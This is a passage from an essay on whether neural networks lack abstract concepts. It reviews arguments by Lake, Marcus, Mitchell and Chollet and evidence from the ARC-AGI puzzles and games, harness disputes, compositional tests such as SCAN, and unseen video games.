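| Need for data, by adding pictures or pre-training | Distribution shift | Yes if the added pictures are varied |
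| Distribution shift, by adding restyled pictures | Small perturbations | Slightly, under a weak attack |
| Distribution shift, by adding restyled pictures | Need for data | Unclear |

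## The argument that the three weaknesses block abstraction

Fixing one weakness often leaves the others in place, so if all three share a cause, the usual fixes don't address it. Several well-known critics of deep learning think the cause is that networks can't form abstract concepts. They have made versions of this argument since 2016, each about the networks of the time.

### How the argument developed

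In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues distinguish recognising patterns from building models. Recognising patterns means finding features that predict the right answer. Building a model means working out what causes what, and using that to explain, imagine and plan. Lake and colleagues think that people mainly build models and that the deep networks of the time mainly recognised patterns.

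Lake and colleagues use handwriting as one example. Networks had nearly matched people at reading digits, but only after training on 6,000 pictures of each digit. A person who sees a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, write new versions of it and divide it into pen strokes. They conclude that the person has learned a concept, which gives them these abilities without further learning.

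Another example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. After 924 hours of practice, DQN scored less than 10% of the professional tester's score. An improved version reached 83%, but it was still at 19% after 116 hours. Two members of Lake's team watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or catching the most fish, whereas DQN would have needed retraining. Later programs learn Atari games from far less play, so these practice times are out of date, but a program could learn one goal quickly and still be unable to switch to another.

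In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten criticisms of deep learning and put its need for data first. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this can immediately work out whether a friend has a schmister, but the networks of 2018 could not learn from a definition. That criticism is out of date, since a current chatbot can use a new word after reading its definition.

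Marcus's example of limited transfer is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The caption of a popular video claimed DeepMind's program had realised that tunnelling through the wall was the best technique. But a more efficient successor to that program failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put a new wall in the middle of the screen. He concluded that such programs had no concept of a wall and had learned only what to do in particular situations.

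Mitchell (2021) points out in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that a vision system can label a photograph of the Golden Gate "a bridge", but people also understand a bridge made of ants, the bridge of a song and a bridge loan. She considers the lack of such abilities "at least partly responsible" for the brittleness of AI systems, which includes their vulnerability to adversarial examples.

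A year later, Shanahan and Mitchell attributed low data efficiency, limited transfer and poor performance on unfamiliar data to a lack of sufficiently general abstractions, without the qualifier "partly". They presented this as a belief and supported it with a comparison between children and programs in a simulated world. In one task, a reward sat on top of a tall pillar, and the player could knock the reward down by pushing a box into the pillar. Of the children, who were aged 6 to 10, 42% solved the task, but none of the programs did. Neither the children's instructions nor their practice levels had included anything on a pillar, though most children have probably used one object to get at another. Shanahan and Mitchell acknowledge that the children, unlike the programs, had years of real-world experience.

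### The argument step by step

Put together, these versions amount to roughly the following argument.

1. A concept keeps what its instances share and leaves out the rest.
2. A learner with the concept of a cow should therefore need few examples to recognise new cows, ignore changes that make no difference to the animal, and cope with new settings.
3. Deep networks do none of these things reliably.
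4. So deep networks lack such concepts.

The conclusion follows only if having a concept guarantees good performance, and in people it doesn't. When Dubey's team changed the pictures in a video game so that ladders no longer looked like ladders, players took much longer, although they still knew what a ladder was. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a slightly altered photograph of a cat that people often called a dog when they had little time to look at it. Those people had the concepts of a cat and a dog but misperceived the photograph.

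Narrow data can cause the same failures. Someone who learned a foreign word only from pictures of cows in pastures might reasonably think it meant "pasture". Weak priors can also cause these failures, because a learner that doesn't already expect animals to move independently of the ground has less reason to connect the word with the animal.

A network can fail even when it has learned the right feature. The networks in Kirichenko's experiments had learned useful features of the birds but gave them too little weight.

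The claim about few examples also needs a qualification. A person can learn "schmister" from one sentence because they already know what a sister is and what ages are, but they may have needed many examples to learn those earlier concepts.

The argument is a proposed explanation, not a proof. Its main attraction is that a single missing ability would account for all three weaknesses. But narrow data, weak priors and imperfect perception could also account for them separately. Separate causes would fit the finding that adversarial training makes networks more resistant to tiny perturbations but more reliant on image backgrounds.

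### Symptom or obstacle

The claim that the three weaknesses stop networks from learning abstract concepts is often confused with the claim that networks have the weaknesses because they lack abstract concepts. Shanahan and Mitchell make the second claim, treating the weaknesses as symptoms.

Mitchell (2021) comes closer to describing an obstacle to abstraction in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She writes that networks learn shortcuts instead of the concepts people are trying to teach them. The network in the Waterbirds experiment, which relied on the background, is an example.

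The clearest example in her work on analogy is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each problem is a grid of nine squares with one missing. The solver works out how the shapes change along the rows and columns, then chooses the missing square from eight candidates. The standard test has only 60 problems, far too few to train a deep network, so researchers wrote programs to generate more.

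One such collection, RAVEN, had 42,000 training problems. The program that generated it made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right answer. So if most of the candidate answers are black, most are pentagons and most are large, the right answer is the large black pentagon. Another team trained a network on the candidate answers alone, without showing it the grid, and it got about 90% right. College students who saw the grid as well got about 84%.

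In this case, researchers generated problems automatically because they needed more data. The problems contained a shortcut, which the network learned instead of the abstract pattern. This supports the claim that the weaknesses block abstraction, at least for that collection. Researchers later removed the flaw, and some methods that had done well on RAVEN did much worse on the corrected version. But Mitchell doubts that a clean collection would solve the problem. Networks that do well on these puzzles after extensive training can't use what they have learned on any other task, and that much practice would invalidate the test for a person.

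The two claims lead to different predictions. If shortcuts are an obstacle, removing them from the data should make a network learn concepts it can use elsewhere. If they are only a symptom, the network will probably find another shortcut or learn a rule that works only for that task. Both claims could be true, since a network without concepts has to rely on shortcuts, and a network that does well with shortcuts has little pressure to learn concepts.

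Sensitivity to tiny perturbations is less clearly an obstacle to abstraction. Non-robust features may lower the loss so much that learning more general features would barely lower it further, but the Raven's puzzles provide no evidence of this.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. This definition combines data efficiency with generalisation. It doesn't treat skill alone as intelligence, because developers can produce any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. A chess program can therefore play well without the general abilities a person needs to learn the game.

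The definition relies on algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it can use t for free. Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough on the test, and T the shortest one that does it perfectly on the training data. Then

generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

Suppose S, the shortest program that can tell cows from camels anywhere, is 1,000 bits long. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, T might only check for green. Turning T into S might take another 950 bits, so the difficulty is 0.95. If the training data include enough cows on beaches to rule out the green test, T and S may be the same program, and the difficulty is 0.

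Priors are the share of S that the system already has when training starts:

priors = (H(S) − H(S | starting system)) / H(S)

If a system starts with enough knowledge of animals to leave only 400 bits to find, its priors are 0.6. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, also measured as a share of H(S). A picture unrelated to the task adds nothing, but a repeated picture counts again if the system failed to absorb it the first time, so slow learners accumulate more experience for the same skill.

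For each task that a system learns, its credit is roughly proportional to

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

A system that needs half as much prior knowledge and experience to reach the same skill gets twice the credit. If the simplest rule that fits the training data is enough for the test, the system gets no credit, however high its score. The measure therefore combines data efficiency and performance on unfamiliar data. No program can calculate H exactly for every case, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring a particular network.

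One of Chollet's examples complicates the idea that a concept should leave out whatever its instances don't share. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but misclassifies the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A good concept has to leave out the details that won't matter later, and a learner may not be able to tell from the training data which those are.

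Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only valid one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

### Concepts that people cannot see

Perhaps networks have concepts that differ from human ones. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric" phenomenon, because ordinary training does not favor the features that people use.

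Buckner, a philosopher, connects this to Goodman's puzzle about why people expect emeralds to stay green rather than turn out to be grue. In 1969, the philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people's sense of which things are similar, because noticing some properties helped their ancestors survive. This gives people a reason to trust the similarities they notice, but it doesn't show that the properties they fail to notice are useless for prediction. Networks that predict how proteins fold, for example, may depend on patterns that no person can grasp.

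Buckner suggests that some of the features that networks use may be artefacts of deep learning, much as a lens flare is an artefact of the camera. A flare can help someone predict where the sun is, but it isn't part of the scene. He argues that researchers need a theory to tell artefacts from real features that only an "alien" perception could detect.

Some evidence suggests that these features are less alien than they seem. Springer and colleagues argue that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so people might be able to interpret many of them. In a 2019 experiment by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, which Buckner himself describes, people looked at meaningless images that networks had labelled with high confidence, and guessed the networks' labels more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks respond to what a thing looks like much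 as people do, but can't distinguish looking like something from being it.

Other evidence suggests that non-robust features are artefacts. Li and colleagues found that these features were much less useful to networks trained without labels.

The reply also applies only to tiny perturbations, not to familiar features such as the grass behind a cow. In Ilyas's experiments, non-robust features predicted labels on new photographs from the usual source. To count as concepts in Shanahan and Mitchell's sense, alien or not, they would also have to work in unfamiliar settings.

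### Prior knowledge or better learning

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' article objected that people and DQN were not really doing the same task, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said the objection restated their own point. People never start from scratch, so a machine that learns like a person needs a way to acquire rich prior knowledge and apply it to new tasks.

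Chollet also attributes people's ability to generalise to their priors. Following a theory in developmental psychology, he lists assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. Dubey's experiments support the view that such assumptions help people learn quickly. But expecting the world to contain objects and agents is itself quite abstract. If priors like these explain fast learning, networks may still lack abstractions, and the disagreement is about whether designers should build them in or networks should learn them from data.

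Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that priors are the whole explanation. In November 2025, he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called obvious and very fundamental. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks models resemble the first.

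Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people powerful priors for seeing and moving. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He infers that people may have a better way of learning. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because mathematics could draw on older priors about number and space, such as those on Chollet's list.

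He offered no measurements and declined to describe his own ideas about the missing principle. His statement is an informed opinion about the models of late 2025, from someone whose company is betting on a new approach. Because it concerns generalisation broadly, it supports the premise that networks cope badly with unfamiliar tasks more than the conclusion that they lack concepts. He thinks machines can probably learn to generalise as people do, since people show that it is possible.

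### More varied data

In 2021, Mitchell wrote that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough for understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing. Shanahan and Mitchell take seriously the possibility that scale could be enough for language. Words already divide the world into objects and relations, so a learner that hears or reads them gets some of its abstractions ready-made.

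Shanahan and Mitchell cite a 2021 experiment in which Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained a program to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. The program did better when it was also trained to describe the objects, even though the test required no language. Shanahan and Mitchell also suggest that a large enough collection of text might lead a large enough network to learn a general way of completing patterns. GPT-3 could already do new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and there was some evidence that it could solve certain analogy problems.

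This was a conjecture, and Sutskever is sceptical of its simplest form. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicts that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do.

Varied training data help in practice, as CLIP's results on natural shifts showed. But on Chollet's definition, they also make the task easier, so recognising a cow on a beach counts for less once a network's training data include beaches.

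## Tests of abstraction in current systems

The pillar task comes from Animal-AI, a 2019 competition for programs that act in a simulated arena. Developers could train their programs in the arena, but the organisers kept the test tasks secret. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) compared the programs with the children. None of the programs solved the pillar task, while 42% of the children did. Shanahan and Mitchell report that 60% of the ten-year-olds solved it. The children did significantly better than the programs on all but the easiest levels.

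An ordinary benchmark tests a skill that a network has already practised. ImageNet, for example, tests a network on new photographs from the same 1,000 categories it was trained on. In a test of abstraction, the rule is new, and the solver sees few or no examples of it. The objects, colours and sizes also vary, so copying the answer to a problem that looks similar seldom works.

The programs of 2019 were trained only in a very limited virtual world, and far more capable systems have since replaced them. Much of the evidence about abstraction in newer systems comes from a series of puzzles called ARC.

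### A puzzle with a new rule

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 together with his definition of intelligence. According to *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025), each task has two to four pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. There are 400 tasks for training and 400 for testing, each with its own rule.

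Here is a simple puzzle of this kind, made up for illustration.

| Grid | What it contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First example | A blue line of 3 squares and a red block of 4 | Only the red block stays |
| Second example | A green block of 4 squares and a yellow line of 5 | Only the yellow line stays |
| Test | A red L-shape of 6 squares and a grey line of 2 | ? |

In both examples the shape with more squares stays, so the answer is a grid that contains only the red L. A solver who saw only the first example might think that blocks stay and lines disappear, but the second example rules that out.

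The solver gets two attempts to draw the whole grid, and an attempt fails if any square is wrong. There are no candidate answers, so a network can't find the solution by comparing them, as one network did with the RAVEN puzzles.

### From puzzles to games

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. For 2025, Hu and colleagues list language models' scores of 15.8% for DeepSeek R1, 44.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Grok 4. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, the foundation co-founded by Chollet that runs the tests.

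ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, appeared in 2025. People with no prior training could solve all its tasks, but the best language models scored about 3% in May of that year. Hu and colleagues report 3.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini. In December, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring at the test's release in March 2026. It compares the number of actions that a program takes on each level with the number taken by the second-best of ten people who were new to the game:

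level score = (person's actions / program's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person took 20 actions and the program took 40, the program scores 0.25 for the level. A program that finishes a game by trying everything will therefore score close to zero. Most people wouldn't score 100% either, since the standard is the second-best player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

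The Decoder reported that the best model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark was released. ARC Prize's revised paper of April 2026 raised the figure to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Two harnesses

Astra's two scores came from different harnesses, the programs that pass each screen of the game to a model and return its move. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record of the game when it gets too long.

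In July, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, which also cut the model's output to about a sixth. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

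Chollet accepts part of the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

The Provider Adapter score seems more informative about abstraction than the Standard score. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The model could evidently work out nearly all the games, so many of its losses on the Standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had worked out. A person who forgot everything but their notes after each move would also do worse. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a system with general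 intelligence should manage with notes alone. The Standard harness is also better for comparing companies.

Astra also needed little experience of each game. On the Provider Adapter harness at its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even programs that solved the games would need more actions than people. Like EfficientZero V2's Atari scores, this result counts against the claim that networks always need more practice than people. However, the comparison counts only actions in the game, not pre-training or the time spent reasoning between moves.

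Later models have done about as well. The table gives percentage scores from ARC Prize's list, by the date of each entry in 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
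| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

The list doesn't name the harness. The list's score for GPT-6 is 99.95%, close to Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100% probably come from developers' own settings too.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on both sets of puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. The harness may account for part of that gap, but a high score on puzzles that include worked examples is still a poor predictor of how well a model will do when it has to discover the rules by acting.

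### Cost

With enough computing power, a program can try a very large number of candidate rules, whereas a person considers only a few. A high score from a program that is expensive to run could therefore reflect a long search more than a good understanding of the puzzle.

That worry was reasonable when OpenAI's o3-preview first did well on ARC-AGI-1. It cost $200 per task to reach 75% and over $1,000 to reach 88%, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.493 per task, about 1/400 of what o3-preview cost.

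Running AI systems on the games is still expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 and covered fewer than the full 135 games, so it averaged more than $139 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Small networks and practice puzzles

Some networks that do well on ARC-AGI-1 are tiny and were not trained on ordinary text or photographs. The Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million parameters, scored about 45%, according to ARC Prize. CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzle it is solving, scored 20% to 34%.

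Hu and colleagues did better by treating each puzzle as a picture. They placed the grids on a larger canvas at random sizes and positions, and trained a vision transformer with 18 million parameters to turn the first grid of each pair into the second. They trained it on the 400 practice tasks, plus 1,000 generated pairs per task. For each test puzzle, they then fine-tuned the network on that puzzle's own two to four examples, along with flipped, rotated and recoloured copies. This took about 70 seconds on one graphics processor.

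The network solved 54.5% of the test puzzles. In an ensemble with a convolutional network, it solved 60.4%, while the average person solves 60.2%. The ensemble also scored higher than GPT-5, which solved 44.0%, but the comparison is rough because GPT-5 was tested on a different set of puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

Prior knowledge explains much of this success. Techniques that gave the network assumptions about pictures, for example that a shape stays the same when it moves or grows, added 27.7 points. When the network was fine-tuned only on each test puzzle, without the practice tasks, it still solved 26.4% of the puzzles.

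The network's method suggests that it often hasn't learned the rule in a general form. It solves each puzzle 510 times, with the grid at different sizes and positions, and picks the most common answers. This voting raised the accuracy of its first choice from 35.9% to 49.8%, so its answer must often have changed with the size or position of the grid. Someone who understood that the larger shape stays would give the same answer wherever the grid was.

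These networks also can only solve ARC puzzles, and they do badly on the harder ones. Hu's ensemble scored 11.1% on ARC-AGI-2. So a system can match the average person on ARC-AGI-1 without having concepts that work outside ARC.

Practice on similar tasks may account for some of large language models' scores too. ARC Prize keeps its official test games private, but a developer can make similar games and train a model on them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the model's jump in score, and the timing doesn't show that the company trained it on such games.

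A hand-made harness can have a similar effect. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness written specially for it and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also get a puzzle right for the wrong reason. Language models usually receive a grid as rows of digits. Suppose that in the made-up puzzle, blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3, yellow is 4 and grey is 5. The rule "keep the shape with the higher digit" fits both examples, since red has a higher digit than blue and yellow has a higher digit than green. On the test grid, the rule keeps the grey line, which is wrong. But if the L had been grey and the line red, the rule would have produced the right grid, and no one could have told from the answer that the model had ignored the shapes' sizes.

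In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues checked for this by asking models for their rules as well as their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles, each built around a basic concept such as inside and outside. When the puzzles were presented as text, some models matched people's accuracy. But the best models' rules often relied on superficial patterns and expressed the intended concept far less often than people's did.

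When 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 were given pictures instead of text, their accuracy dropped sharply, but many of the rules they wrote still expressed the intended concept. In those cases, the models had found the rule but couldn't apply it correctly. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract on text and understated it on pictures. Judging abstraction by the written rules assumes that they match what the model actually did, which isn't certain for models or for people.

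Models also inferred wrong rules in the games. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game and used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' written reasoning. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* describes a game in which Claude Opus finished the first level in 37 steps under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. It then failed the second level, which required it to match shapes exactly.

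Later levels of a game are harder to pass with a wrong rule and count for more in the score, so scores near 100% are better evidence that a model has found the real rules than a correct answer to a single puzzle. Astra's behaviour in a separate test, where it could write and run programs, also suggests that it found the real rules. It wrote one program to find its way through a maze, then others to handle fights and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

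### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Another way to test for abstraction is to change one rule of a task that a model does well. A model that has a general concept should be able to adjust, while the accuracy of one that has mostly learned the usual answers should fall.

Letter-string analogies are one test of abstraction. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "rst" should change to "rsu", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as college students on problems like these. The following year, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the test with altered alphabets, which they showed to both the people and the models. For instance, if "b" and "u" swap places, "rst" should become "rsb". People still did well, but the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

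Webb and his colleagues replied that the models were bad at counting positions in a list, and that this had little to do with analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems too. As in the dispute about harnesses, a model that can draw the analogy can still fail at a simpler step the task requires. But a model that needs to count through the new alphabet is still using a different method from most people, who can look for the letter after "t".

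In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found a similar result with arithmetic in other bases. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but made many more mistakes in base 9, even though it mostly passed a separate test of how base 9 works. In base 9, each column holds the digits 0 to 8. To add 45 and 36, one first adds 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The answer is 82, whereas in base 10 it would be 81.

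People who are new to base 9 also make mistakes, so a model can lose some accuracy and still have the concept of addition. These experiments are good evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-4 relied partly on familiarity. They don't show how much the models of 2026, which can work out the hidden rules of entire games, still rely on it.

### Known parts in new combinations

Someone who knows what "twice" means and has just learned the verb "jump" can immediately jump twice. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used SCAN, a small invented set of commands, to test whether networks could do this. The training data contained many commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but "jump" appeared only on its own. Recurrent networks, then the standard type for language, correctly interpreted about 1% of the new commands containing "jump".

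Two later results show that this wasn't a fixed limit of neural networks. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples of splitting a command into parts and solving the parts in order. The model got at least 99% of SCAN right, compared with 16% when the examples used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. However, the researchers supplied the method for splitting up the commands, and finding that method is a large part of the problem.

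In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a network to recombine words, using a long series of small invented languages whose words changed meaning from one language to the next. On a language it hadn't seen, the network did about as well as people and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. It still had trouble with kinds of generalisation that its training hadn't covered, such as producing sequences longer than those it was trained on.

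A much newer model shows signs of the same pattern. Guanghan Ning maintains Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

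Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The test covers one game from one collection, and Opus 5 scored less than a third of what the best models now score on ARC-AGI-3. But Witness has an advantage over ARC-AGI-3 as a test of new combinations, because developers have had less chance to prepare for its format.

### Unseen video games

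Commercial video games are more varied than any of these tests. In 2026, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued that AI systems still can't learn new games the way people can. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they wrote that a language model playing a game it has not seen will meet with "almost certain failure".

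Their explanation is that game designers rely on what people already know. A player who has handled objects since infancy brings that experience to every new game, while a model may learn when to jump between blocks in Minecraft without having any concept of jumping. Programs that master one game through millions of attempts often fail after small changes to its design. Togelius and his colleagues propose testing whether a system can win each of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about the time a person needs, without having trained on any of them.

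Some of the article's evidence is old. Its figure of four million keyboard inputs for a program to finish a game appears to come from Dubey's experiment, which used a program from 2017.

The claim of almost certain failure is also out of date for newer models. The best ones now finish nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose official versions are private. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed and the card game Slay the Spire. Guides to both games are widely available online, but the model also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after its training cutoff. The model could still have known a good deal about how the sequel works from the first game, and one win doesn't show how often it would succeed.

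These results fall short of winning 100 different commercial games in the playing time a person would need. The ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to move, and their rules and goals are fixed. Many commercial games run in real time, and some, such as the western Red Dead Redemption, partly let the player decide what counts as winning.
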